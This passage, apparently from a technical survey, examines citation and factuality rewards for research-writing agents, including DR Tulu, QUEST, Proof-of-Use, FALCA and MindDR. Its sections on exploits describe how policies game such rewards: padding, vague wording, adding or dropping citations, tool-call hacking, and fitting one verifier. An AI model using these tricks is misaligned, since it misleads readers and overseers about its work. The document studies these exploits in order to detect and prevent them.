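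The researchers tested the method on four models and five sets of questions. At the median, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38 per cent and the number of supported ones rose by 46 per cent, as measured by checkers not used in training. A sentence-level reward without the tests for copying and empty sentences still led to an exploit in nearly every setting.

A research report sometimes needs to quote a statute or a definition exactly, and this method would treat the quotation like an unsupported claim. Developers could exempt text in quotation marks up to a total length limit, so that the policy can't exempt the whole report by putting it in quotation marks.

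### Shorter reports

A model can avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims, as in the 14-word answers above. Chen, Asai and colleagues also saw this with Binary RAR, their all-or-nothing reward. With a drift penalty of 0.001, the model wrote very short answers that scored well but contained little information. Tripling the penalty fixed this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first trained their model to imitate the most precise of ten responses to each prompt. Precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 per cent, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

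For DPO, they paired responses so that the better one led by more than 10 percentage points in precision and its length was within 10 per cent of the other's. Without the length limit, the better response would usually be the shorter one, since removing false statements shortens an answer, and the model would learn to be brief. They dropped any prompt without a suitable pair, which left about 3,700 pairs from 4,000 prompts.

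The resulting model made 25.7 supported claims per answer, slightly more than the original model. However, a GPT-4o judge preferred its answers to the original's only 37.8 per cent of the time, so matching lengths did not preserve quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues used the same 10 per cent limit for their DPO baseline. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues, copying still increased when pairs were matched on it, but by less.

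A model that shortens its answers is not always exploiting the reward. On biographies, Binary RAR with a suitable penalty cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly removed errors.

### Padding and vague wording

A policy can also raise its score by adding claims that are certain to pass. If 27 of a report's 36 claims are supported, its score is 0.75. Adding 12 trivial supported claims raises the score to 0.81 (39 of 48), but the nine unsupported claims remain.

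In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers later trained versions with different parts of their reward switched on. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the GPT-4o judge picked the trained model's answer over the original model's.

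| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and a small bonus for detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small bonus for detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large bonus for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

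The bonus for detail raised both factual measures, but the answers got worse because the model added general facts that had little to do with the question. Rewarding answers that a judge preferred to the original model's answers reversed this decline, unless the bonus for detail was large.

Chen, Asai and colleagues found the same exploit when they used VeriScore as a reward. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general instructions, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. In the outputs they examined, the model added irrelevant facts and replaced informative details with broad, trivially true statements. Giving credit for every claim that the evidence didn't contradict also led to irrelevant true statements. To limit such damage in their own runs, they stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10 per cent.

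Vague wording has a similar effect. A page that reports a 14 per cent rise in sales supports "sales rose" as well as "sales rose by 14 per cent", and the vaguer claim is safer if the policy might get the figure wrong. The vacuity test would miss the vaguer claim, because the question alone doesn't establish that sales rose. Rubric criteria that require the figure would penalise it. No study has measured whether a citation reward makes research reports vaguer.

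### Adding and dropping citations

QUEST's fact score counts pairs of a fact and a URL. A report with five supported pairs and three unsupported ones scores 0.63. If the model adds a second supporting page to each of the five supported claims, the score rises to 10 of 13, or 0.77, even though the unsupported claims haven't changed.

DR Tulu's reward also encourages the policy to add sources. The judge reads all of a claim's snippets together, so each extra snippet is another chance of finding support. It rates the relevance of the combined text, so an irrelevant snippet among relevant ones may not lower the score. The software calculates the share of IDs that exist, so adding real IDs reduces the effect of an invented one.

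The evidence that models add citations to raise their scores is indirect. The scoring model that Naboulsi trained favoured answers with more citations, but no policy was trained on its scores. Counting each claim once, however many sources it cites, would remove the incentive in QUEST's formula. Where a reward checks a claim against all its cited snippets joined together, the verifier could check each source separately and deduct credit for any that adds no support.

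A model can also raise its score by dropping citations. QUEST's fact score ignores uncited claims, so a report with one sound citation and thirty uncited claims gets a perfect score. A model exploiting this would cite sources for safe statements and leave risky ones uncited. No study reports a policy learning to do this, and a rubric that requires sources would discourage it. DR Tulu's check on uncited claims and the coverage factor used by Wan and colleagues also reduce the incentive.

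### Proof-of-Use

A citation check shows whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the agent used the source. An agent could answer from memory and cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem in agents that search for short answers. Developers usually reward these agents for correct formatting and a correct final answer. In tool-call hacking, as the paper defines it, an agent earns that reward with well-formed tool calls, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The agent may settle on one tool whatever the question, or its reasoning may stay the same when the results change.

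Their agent has to commit to its evidence before it reasons. Every tool returns passages with IDs. From the second step on, the agent must first state whether the last results were helpful, and if they were, list the IDs of the passages it relies on. The reward has three parts:

- **Citation.** Each step earns +1 if the statement is readable and consistent and cites only IDs that the tool returned, and −1 otherwise. "Yes" needs at least one ID and "no" must have none. The software averages the steps, and an agent that never calls a tool gets 0.
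- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The software picks one step with a valid statement and changes its evidence. If the agent said "yes", the software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and rewards a fall in the probability of "yes". If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6. If the agent said "no", the software replaces a passage with invented text that looks relevant and rewards a rise.
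- **Answer.** This part combines two scores: α × support + (1 − α) × correctness. For support, GPT-4o-mini judges how well the cited passages back the answer. The weight α falls as the policy's average correctness rises, so support matters most early in training.

The total is the mean of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. An agent that exploits one part can lose reward on another. For example, an agent that always said "no" could earn the full citation reward but would have no passages to support its answer.

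The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on example runs from GPT-5, then trained it with GRPO on two sets of multi-step questions. The agent could search the web, read pages, search local documents and query a knowledge graph. They compared it with DeepResearcher, an existing agent with web tools; with DeepResearcher+, which they trained on the same tools but with the ordinary reward; and with their own agent after imitation learning alone. The table shows scores from a judge model.

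| Questions | Proof-of-Use | DeepResearcher+ | DeepResearcher | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (in training) | 67.2 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 45.5 |
| 2Wiki (in training) | 78.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 41.9 |
| Natural Questions | 67.2 | 58.7 | 61.9 | 56.0 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 60.6 |
| MuSiQue | 34.1 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 12.4 |
| Bamboogle | 74.6 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 35.2 |
| PopQA | 61.2 | 54.5 | 52.7 | 41.4 |

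Proof-of-Use beat DeepResearcher+ by 4.2 to 10.6 points. When scored by word overlap with the correct answers, it led by only 0.6 to 7.6 points, and another system did better on three of the seven sets.

DeepResearcher+ made 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and 3.2 per cent to the page reader, while Proof-of-Use spread its calls more evenly. Heavy use of search isn't proof of hacking, since search snippets can be enough for a short answer. Two other tests are more informative. In the first, adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score on a set of biomedical questions from 38.9 to 31.8, but lowered Proof-of-Use's only from 45.6 to 43.9. In the second, the researchers replaced the text of tool results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while Proof-of-Use marked the result unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers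 describe this as typical but show one example and give no rates.

The comparison with DeepResearcher+ doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Proof-of-Use was also first trained to imitate GPT-5's example runs and had to state its evidence at each step, and the paper doesn't mention either for DeepResearcher+. A cleaner control would train the agent with only the ordinary reward after imitation learning. In more direct tests of individual parts, changing the evidence at two steps instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result, and removing the support score made training unstable.

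The sensitivity reward tests only the agent's "yes" or "no", not the reasoning that follows. An agent could judge its evidence correctly and still answer from memory. The paper also measures whether answers are correct, not whether they are faithful to the evidence. A closer test for a report writer would be to remove a cited passage from the agent's context and measure whether the claim that cites it becomes less probable.

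### Writing for one verifier

A model can also learn wording that a particular verifier tends to accept. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used a verifier that rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the policy learned the styles that the verifier favoured. The same could happen with a verifier that checks claims one at a time, but the studies here don't test for it. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training rewards were not always the best on benchmarks. They suggest, among other explanations, that a model may adapt to its training judge's preferences.

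A common precaution is to use different models for training and evaluation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models, but both of their checkers follow the VeriScore method, so they may share its weaknesses, and no human checked the results. Pham and colleagues evaluated with a judge from a different model family than the training checker, and human annotators confirmed the drop in errors.

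### Signs to track during a run

Developers can have the policy answer a fixed set of prompts every few hundred steps and compare the results with the initial policy's.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per report, total and supported | Supported claims fall | Making fewer claims |
| Length and refusals | Reports shrink or refusals rise | Making fewer claims |
| Length and rubric score | Reports grow but the rubric score doesn't | Padding |
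| Share of words in long exact matches with the tool log | The share rises | Copying |
| Citations per claim | The number rises but support per claim doesn't | Adding sources |
| Share of claims without a citation | The share rises | Dropping citations |
| Score from a second verifier | It lags behind the training score | Writing for one verifier |

Pham and colleagues set limits in advance, counting an exploit when copying, vacuous sentences or refusals exceeded the original model's level by a set margin, or when length fell below a set fraction of the original model's. Developers can do the same, then read the reports that cross a limit.

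The second verifier should come from another model family and should never contribute to the reward, or the policy will adapt to it too. If the training verifier's score rises from 0.80 to 0.92 while the second verifier's rises from 0.78 to 0.80, most of the gain probably comes from wording that suits the training verifier. The rate at which the two agree on individual claims is also useful, but it can rise because the policy is writing more copied and trivial claims, which pass almost any verifier.

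## Handling sources that are wrong, outdated or contradictory

A policy that avoids every exploit above can still write false reports by copying errors from its sources. Suppose an agent is writing about the Leeds plant, which employs 350 people. The agent has opened the company's annual report, which gives the correct figure, and a trade directory, which gives 450. Nine of the ten claims in the agent's report have one sound source each. The table shows how the agent's report scores with different versions of the tenth claim, if the verifier makes no mistakes.

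| How the report gives the headcount | True? | QUEST's fact score | DR Tulu's citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450, citing the directory | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 350, citing the annual report | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 350 from memory, citing the directory | Yes | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 350 from memory, without a citation | Yes | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 350, citing both pages | Yes | 0.91 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

A writer who copies the directory's error gets full marks under both formulas. A writer who remembers the right figure but still cites the directory loses reward. Under QUEST, a writer who finds the right figure in the annual report and cites both pages also loses reward, because the directory counts as a failed citation. DR Tulu's score for citing both pages depends on how its judge treats joined snippets that disagree.

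Suppose a GRPO group contains the four reports that cite a source for the headcount, and each has a rubric score of 1. In the order of the table, QUEST gives them total rewards of 1.000, 1.000, 0.975 and 0.977, so their advantages are +1.00, +1.00, −1.09 and −0.90. The update reinforces the false report as strongly as the true report that cites the annual report, and it discourages the other two reports, which are also true. A rubric criterion that stated the headcount could change this, but only if the model that wrote the criterion had the right figure.

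### One bad page, an old page and two pages that disagree

In this example, software could have found the disagreement because both pages were in the log. If the agent had opened only the directory, the log would contain no sign of the error, and a check limited to logged pages would pass the claim however carefully the verifier read them. Catching the error would take outside evidence or a reason to distrust trade directories.

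A page can also be out of date. If the annual report from 2019 correctly gives the plant's headcount as 350 and the plant now employs 400 people, the agent makes a mistake by writing that the plant "employs 350 people". Writing "employed 350 people in 2019" fixes it without another source. A verifier can require the year only if it has the page's date, so the log should record each page's publication date as well as the fetch time, and software should attach the publication date to every passage it sends. This matters more with the page cache that Xie and colleagues use, because the agent may read a copy that the live site has since updated.

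Two logged pages that differ may not conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reprints a prompt by Cattan and colleagues (2025) for having a language model sort search results into types. The "no conflict" type covers results that differ only in wording or detail, such as "unique" and "not seen before" as meanings of the name Apoorva. Complementary information covers questions with several valid answers, such as whether public transport is faster than driving in cities. Another type covers opposing opinions and contradictory research. A report can ignore differences in wording, but it should name the conditions when the answer depends on the city, and present both sides when researchers disagree. The two headcounts need yet another treatment, because one of them is wrong.

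### How well models handle conflicting documents

According to Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, earlier work found that 25 per cent of open-domain questions brought up contradictory evidence, even when the questions were unambiguous. Their own metric splits an answer into atomic claims and labels each claim against each document as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The metric gives two scores, and lower is better for both:

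count score = claims in conflict / all claims

ratio score = average over claims of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

In one of their examples, each of an answer's six claims has at least one supporting document, so FActScore would give the answer 1.0. Other documents contradict four of the claims, so the count score is 0.67 and the ratio score is 0.38.

Neither score shows which side of a conflict is true. In the Leeds example, one page supports "450" and contradicts "350", and the other does the reverse, so both claims get a ratio of 0.5. The count score also leaves out any claim that every document contradicts, because a claim with no support isn't in conflict. A developer who used the count score as a reward would still need a support check.

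To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with documents from existing datasets and had Gemini 3.5 Flash decide whether each claim was in conflict.

| Dataset | Origin of the disagreement | Conflicts found | Claims without conflict correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA | Passages altered to contradict the original | 90.6% | 100% |
| MacNoise, Natural Questions | Inserted false passages | 88.3% | 96.2% |
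| MacNoise, TriviaQA | Inserted false passages | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| AmbigDocs | Ambiguous questions, some with answers from different years | 84.2% | 100% |
| ConflictingQA | Contentious questions on the open web | 93.5% | 83.5% |
| All | | 90.1% | 97.7% |

The model missed the most conflicts in AmbigDocs, where one question asks for the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, and passages may give figures from different times. Its false alarm rate was highest on contentious questions, though that rate is based on only 79 claims, 13 of which it wrongly flagged. If one claim in ten on such topics were in real conflict, about 61 per cent of the model's alarms would be false, given its error rates on these questions.

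Liu and colleagues inspected 50 errors, about a third of the total. In 28, the dataset's label was wrong, sometimes because the answer had gone out of date. Another 11 involved a page that contradicted itself. One article reported research suggesting that cats can read human emotions, but ended by saying that they can't read minds. The label was "support", but the model chose "contradict". A verifier that reads only the closing passage of such a page would make the same mistake.

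Models found conflicts more easily than they wrote about them. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting passages on 100 contentious questions, and 51 to 54 per cent of the claims in their answers were in conflict. Two prompts that asked for balance lowered the share by at most two percentage points, and the more forceful one raised Qwen3's share to 56 per cent. The ratio scores, between 0.14 and 0.19, imply that on average at most about a third of the relevant documents opposed a contested claim, so the models mostly sided with the majority.

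Some of this may come from how answers are split into claims. If an answer reads "some vets think that cats understand emotions, while others disagree", and the splitter keeps only "cats understand emotions", it turns a balanced sentence into a contested claim. The splitter must therefore keep attributions as well as hedges.

### Checking each claim against the rest of the log

The most direct way to handle pages that disagree is to have the verifier check whether the cited page supports the claim, then give a second verdict on whether any other logged page contradicts it. Checking 36 claims against each of 30 logged pages, with four 256-token passages per page, would take 1.1 million tokens per report. Searching the whole log once for each claim and keeping the best eight passages would take about 74,000 tokens, roughly twice as many as the support check alone. Word matching should work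 fairly well for this search, since two pages that disagree about a number usually share the words around it.

A verifier is more likely to raise a false alarm about a claim when it checks the claim against more pages. If it wrongly reports a contradiction in 1 per cent of comparisons, and its errors are independent, 26 per cent of claims checked against 30 pages will get at least one false alarm. With eight passages, the figure is 8 per cent.

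The check also gives the agent a reason to read less, because each extra page can reveal a contradiction but can't remove one. Developers could compare every report with the pages opened by all the rollouts for that prompt. The agent would then gain nothing by leaving the annual report unopened. It would sometimes lose reward because of a page it never opened, but it controls how widely it searches.

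Binary RAR, by Chen, Asai and colleagues, is the closest trained example so far. It checks for contradictions but doesn't require support. None of the citation rewards described above checks for contradictions across the log, though RioRAG, covered in the next section, uses cross-source checks.

### Rewarding dates and attribution

A sentence such as "the 2019 annual report gave 350 staff" stays true when the plant grows, and it lets the reader judge the source. Developers have trained a system to do a narrow version of this. *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes MindDR, a research system from the carmaker Li Auto, whose reports often presented old forecasts as if they were still about the future. One report written after 2025 included the sentence "By 2025, the global VR/AR training market will reach tens of billions". This would be acceptable if it named the organisation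 that made the forecast and the year it did so.

To find these errors, software first searches for past dates near words such as "will" or "is expected to". A language model then reads the sentence and its neighbours and decides whether they name a forecaster. The researchers trained the report-writing model with DPO on 1,800 examples about dates and another set about broken tables. Its rate of undated or unattributed forecasts fell from 6.2 to 2.0 per cent, while its score on DeepResearch Bench stayed at 50.1. On the company's own benchmark, the rates for other systems ran from 3.2 per cent for Kimi to 14.0 per cent for Doubao.

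The test is easy to satisfy, because a phrase as vague as "a research institute" counts as a forecaster, and it doesn't check whether the institute made the forecast. A citation verifier could check this, since the attribution is a claim about a source. Nobody in these studies has trained a writer to give dates for ordinary facts, such as headcounts and prices.

If attribution is rewarded, a policy could pass on any error by naming its source, because "The directory lists 450 staff" is faithful and true even if the directory is wrong. A report in which all 36 claims began this way would also be tiresome to read. Rewarding attribution only for forecasts, figures that change and disputed claims would avoid most of the clutter.

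### Reliability weights and independent evidence

A reward could also give more credit for claims from better sources. None of the formulas in the earlier sections does this, and a careless version would backfire. Suppose a report has eight supported claims from reliable pages, each with a weight of 1, and two unsupported claims that cite a forum, each with a weight of 0.2. If the software divides by the sum of the weights, the report scores 8 / 8.4 = 0.95, compared with 0.80 for an unweighted average, so the low weight reduces the penalty for misquoting the forum. Dividing by the number of claims restores the 0.80, but then two correctly quoted forum claims would add only 0.04, and the policy would learn to avoid subjects that only forums cover.

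Reliability also depends on the claim. A company's website is a good source for its headcount and a poor one for the safety of its products. A list of trusted domains can't account for this, and a policy trained on such a list would learn to cite the domains on it. A judge model could rate each page for each claim instead, but its errors would be systematic. For example, it might rate any page with an academic layout as reliable.

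Of the remedies here, only independent evidence can catch a single bad page. The reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues checks claims against a fresh web search, though for a model that answers without sources. Adding this check to a citation reward would take about one search per claim, and searches were the largest expense in the cost estimates above. Checking only a random sample of claims would reduce that expense. The search may still return sites that copied the directory's figure.

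With GRPO, the policy learns from the check only when some rollouts in a group found the annual report and others copied 450 from the directory. Over many prompts, the check would still favour agents that look for a second source, whereas a support check never favours them.

### What QUEST, FALCA and MindDR reward

Three trained systems include some procedure for conflicting evidence, but their rewards measure it to very different degrees.

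In QUEST, GPT-5-mini writes notes that sort what the agent has learned into trusted, untrusted and uncertain claims. Its instructions are to list a claim as trusted if a visited page states it explicitly and unambiguously, and as untrusted if other pages contradict it. Partial or conflicting evidence goes into the uncertain list, with the exact page or search that might settle the matter. When two pages conflict, the notes should record which looks more authoritative.

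In the Leeds example, an agent that opened the directory first would have 450 in its trusted list, and it would have instructions not to look up trusted facts again unless they weren't enough to answer the question. Because a fact needs only one page to be trusted, the store protects against disagreements the agent has already found but does little to uncover new ones.

Xie and colleagues taught their model this format before reinforcement learning, using about 309,000 examples of notes. The training stage that included these examples improved results overall, but it also taught the model to extract information from web pages, so the effect of the notes alone is unknown. The reinforcement-learning reward has no term for the store. It checks cited pages one at a time, and a wrong entry in the trusted list is not penalized if its source page contains the same error.

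*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rewarding the behaviour itself. Its system gives short answers to hard search questions. A Searcher proposes candidates, and separate copies of the model, called Falsifiers, each try to refute one. A Falsifier searches for counterevidence and returns "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", with its sources and suggestions for further searches. The Searcher's instructions state that before it finishes, "unresolved contradictions must be resolved or explicitly judged non-decisive". In one run, the Searcher proposed Alibaba, a Falsifier found that the listing year and two facts about the chief financial officer didn't fit, and the Searcher then switched to VNET, the correct answer.

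The reward combines the correctness of the final answer, progress on intermediate steps, and a judge model's score for each turn. It has no separate term for following the instruction. The judge rates each turn from −1 (harmful) to 2 (critical), and software rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. A turn can earn a high rating for resolving a conflict in the evidence, finding reliable evidence or refuting a weak hypothesis.

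| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model, no Falsifier | 51.8 |
| Original model with Falsifiers | 55.5 |
| FALCA | 64.7 |
| FALCA without Falsifiers | 52.8 |
| FALCA without reinforcement learning | 60.5 |
| FALCA without rewards for steps and turns | 60.1 |

Looking for counterevidence clearly helped, and the model had to learn how to use it. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the model for resolving conflicts, because Dou and colleagues removed the rewards for steps and turns together. Their method also relies on a known correct answer to settle whether the agent believed the right page, and a report writer has no such answer.

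MindDR makes the boldest claim and has the least in its reward to back it. *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* presents one training stage as teaching the report writer to resolve conflicting information. The reward for that stage adds up a rubric score, a citation score and penalties for bad formatting. The rubric judge reads the task, the criteria, the report and a reference report, but no sources, so it can't tell that two pages disagreed. The citation score has three levels:

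- +0.1 if the report has at least 70 per cent as many citations as the reference report, and at least that many are valid
- −0.1 if it has enough citations but too few valid ones
- −1 if it has too few citations

A citation is valid if its description is similar enough to the cited passage. A claim of 450 staff that cites the directory would pass, whatever the annual report contained. The researchers also trained on examples without retrieved pages, which raised the rubric score from 48.8 to 50.6, but these examples contain no conflicts to resolve. A criterion that asks for a balanced analysis could reward discussing disagreements, but the reward doesn't check whether the writer chose the right side.

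None of the systems covered here was trained with a reward for stating a disagreement. Liu and colleagues fed conflict signals back to a model and found that its answers became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But their metric could be exploited if it were used as a reward, because it counts a document as supporting a claim if the document supports any part of the claim. A policy could then add "although some sources differ" to everything and still get credit. Developers would need to give credit for a stated disagreement only when the log contains one, and to check that the report describes both sides correctly. They would also need to keep one unreliable website from making a settled fact look disputed.

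### Reporting sources accurately or being right

These designs reflect a disagreement about the writer's job. One view is that a report writer should say accurately what the sources contain, and the reader or the source's author is responsible for the rest. The other is that people read reports in order to act on them, so a wrong number is a mistake even when it is well cited.

The best argument for sticking to sources is that a model's memory is often less accurate than the pages it reads. Suppose the pages are wrong about 2 per cent of facts, the model's memory is wrong about 10 per cent, and the errors are independent. When the two disagree, memory is right only about 15 per cent of the time, so a model that always overrode its sources would add more than five errors for each one it fixed. If the pages were wrong about 5 per cent of facts and memory about 1 per cent, memory would be right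 in 84 per cent of disagreements. Which is more reliable therefore depends on the subject, and a research agent is most useful on obscure subjects, where memory is weakest.

This view requires more than current rewards check, though. A writer that has read both pages and gives only the directory's figure has not reported its sources accurately, even though its one citation is sound. The duty to report sources implies checking the pages in the log for contradictions and mentioning any in the report.

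The view that the writer must be right implies a factuality reward, which a writer could earn by stating 350 from memory with no citation or an invented one. The reader then has a correct number but no way to know that it is correct. The verifier can't inspect the plant either. It compares the claim with other pages, chosen by the developers' search instead of the agent's. In practice, the two views differ over which pages count and whether the writer has to show them.

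A reward can mostly satisfy both. It should never credit a writer for overriding a source without citing another, and it should depend on a judgment about reliability only when logged pages conflict. The table applies an untested rule of this kind to the Leeds example.

| How the report gives the headcount | Credit for the claim |
|---|---|
| 350, citing the annual report | 1 |
| Both figures, each with its source, and a reason to prefer the annual report | 1 |
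| 450, citing the directory, without mentioning the annual report | 0.5 |
| 350 from memory, citing the directory or nothing | 0 |

If the verifier can't tell which page is better, a report would get full credit only for giving both figures, and 0.5 for giving just one, because the contradiction might be a false alarm.

An agent that opened only the directory would still get full credit for 450. Developers can measure how often this happens by running independent searches on a few hundred claims that the verifier accepted. If the cited page is wrong for 1 per cent of them, a search for every claim in training is hard to justify. If it is wrong for 10 per cent, the agent is choosing poor sources, and developers should examine the reward for its searches before the reward for its claims.

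## Reported effects on agents that search and cite

Shao and colleagues report a large improvement in DR Tulu's citations, but their experiments don't show how much of it came from the citation reward. Xie and colleagues don't report results for a version of QUEST trained without its citation term. A third group trained search agents with and without a citation-based reward in otherwise identical training, but their main results measure whether answers are correct rather than whether citations are sound.

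### DR Tulu's citations before and after training

Shao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on example runs, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps over 70 days. At each step, the model wrote eight reports for each of 32 prompts, about a million reports in total. GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports against the rubrics and judged their citations.

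The citation results come from AstaBench's report-writing test, which has 100 questions about scientific literature. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each report on a rubric, answer precision (how much of the answer is relevant), citation precision, and citation recall. The benchmark score is the average of the four.

| System | Rubric | Answer precision | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
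| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools | 42.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 81.4 | 91.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 91.5 | 95.6 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 83.1 | 98.3 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision by 25.2 points and its citation recall by 20.0, about twice as much as fine-tuning had added. The model's overall score on the benchmark rose by 16 points, and the two citation scores account for about 70 per cent of that rise. Ai2 ScholarQA scored higher on both citation measures without this training, by running Claude Sonnet through a fixed sequence of retrieval and writing steps.

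The model that judged citations in this test comes from a different company than GPT-4.1-mini, which judged them in training, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from wording that suits the training judge. But Shao and colleagues report no human check of the citations. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study usually found this benchmark's judge too lenient, so the true precision may be lower than 90.5.

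The training and test judges are more alike on some of the other tests. GPT-4.1-mini scored both the training reports and ResearchQA, one of the four main benchmarks. GPT-4.1 scored the answers to questions about gene variants, where DR Tulu had more cited claims with full support than Qwen3-8B with the same tools. That comparison also leaves out the fine-tuned model, so the effect of reinforcement learning can't be separated from that of imitation.

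Printed examples of DR Tulu's data suggest another reason for caution. In an example run written for fine-tuning, a sentence in the writer's own words has no citation, and the next sentence, inside the citation tags, repeats the cited snippet almost word for word. In an answer by the trained model about a gene variant, cited statements also follow uncited ones that make much the same point. A citation check will nearly always pass a copied sentence, but readers are likely to rely on the uncited one. This may be one reason why precision ended so much higher than recall. Shao and colleagues don't report how common the pattern is.

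### What the ablation at step 650 can show

The citation reward was slow to compute. With 256 reports per step and about 36 citations in each, GPT-4.1-mini would have to judge roughly 9,000 citations at every step. To measure what the reward contributed, Shao and colleagues trained two copies of the step-650 model to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without, keeping all other settings the same.

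| Training from step 650 to 1,300 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | AstaBench | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without the citation reward | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The DR Tulu paper attributes most of the model's gains to the rubric reward. This is reasonable for the average score, but the experiment can't show that the citation reward was unnecessary, because both copies of the model had already trained with it for 650 steps. The comparison tests only whether continuing to use it helps.

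The table also provides little information about citations because it gives only overall scores. Citation precision and recall make up half of the AstaBench score and therefore an eighth of the average. If both had fallen by 10 points without the reward, the average would have dropped by 1.25 points, and small gains elsewhere could have offset the drop.

The copy trained without the reward still cited much better than the model had before reinforcement learning. It scored 86.7 on AstaBench, so its citation precision and recall must have averaged at least 73.4, even if its other two scores were a perfect 100. That average was 58.5 before reinforcement learning.

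The differences between the two copies are too small to interpret. Shao and colleagues evaluated the finished model twice with the same page reader, once for their main results and once to compare page readers. The model scored 88.3 and then 87.2 on AstaBench, and 52.8 and then 54.0 on HealthBench. Variation of this size could easily produce a gap of 0.3 points on AstaBench.

The longer main run gives a different impression from the ablation. Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off after step 650 because it had converged and was slowing training. They turned it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation performance was dropping. The ablation ended at step 1,300, so it may have been too short to show a slow decline. The final scores of 90.5 and 71.6 come from a model trained with the reward for its last 650 steps.

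This drop is some of the best evidence that the reward matters, although there was no control group and Shao and colleagues don't report the size of the drop. Other changes during those 2,700 steps, such as the new rubric criteria, could also have weakened the citations. If the reward did repair them, developers may not need to use it throughout training, since it was on for only about a third of DR Tulu's.

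The timing of the gains also suggests an early effect. Shao and colleagues include citations in the score for only one of the four benchmarks, AstaBench.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | Step 1,000 | Step 4,000 | Share of the gain made by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstaBench | 72.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 | 84% |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 | 28% |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 24% |
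| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 40.1 | 45.4 | 17% |

Shorter runs show the same pattern. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier fine-tuned model for 500 steps with each of three kinds of fixed rubric: one general rubric for every question, rubrics written without search, and rubrics written from search results. The AstaBench score rose by 7.2, 9.8 and 9.4 points respectively, while scores on the other benchmarks changed by between −3.6 and +0.4. Even training with the general rubric was followed by a large gain on AstaBench, which suggests that something the three runs had in common was responsible.

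The citation reward is one possible explanation, since Shao and colleagues kept it on in their ablations until step 650. But these runs also trained only on questions about scientific literature, which is what AstaBench tests, and that could be the explanation instead. Separate citation scores for these runs would help to decide between the two.

The early gain didn't depend on a strong verifier. In another run, Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge of both rubrics and citations. At step 1,000 that run scored 85.3 on AstaBench, compared with 85.8 for the main run. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the final scoring for both runs, so the result can't be explained only by the model learning the small judge's preferences.

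Shao and colleagues also tried using a citation check to select training data. They had the fine-tuned model generate new runs on some of its training prompts and kept long reports only if they scored above 0.6 on both rubric coverage and citation precision. Fine-tuning on the selected runs made the model slightly better, but after reinforcement learning it did worse on HealthBench and AstaBench than a model trained without this extra fine-tuning. Because the filter used both scores, these results don't show the effect of the citation check alone.

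A direct test would train two copies of the fine-tuned model for the full 4,000 steps and give only one of them the citation reward from the first step. It would repeat each run with several random seeds and report citation precision and recall separately. The full run used about 27,000 GPU hours, so six full runs (three per arm) would use about 162,000. Runs of 1,000 steps would use roughly a quarter of that and still cover the period when AstaBench scores rose fastest.

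### QUEST's gains on open-ended tasks

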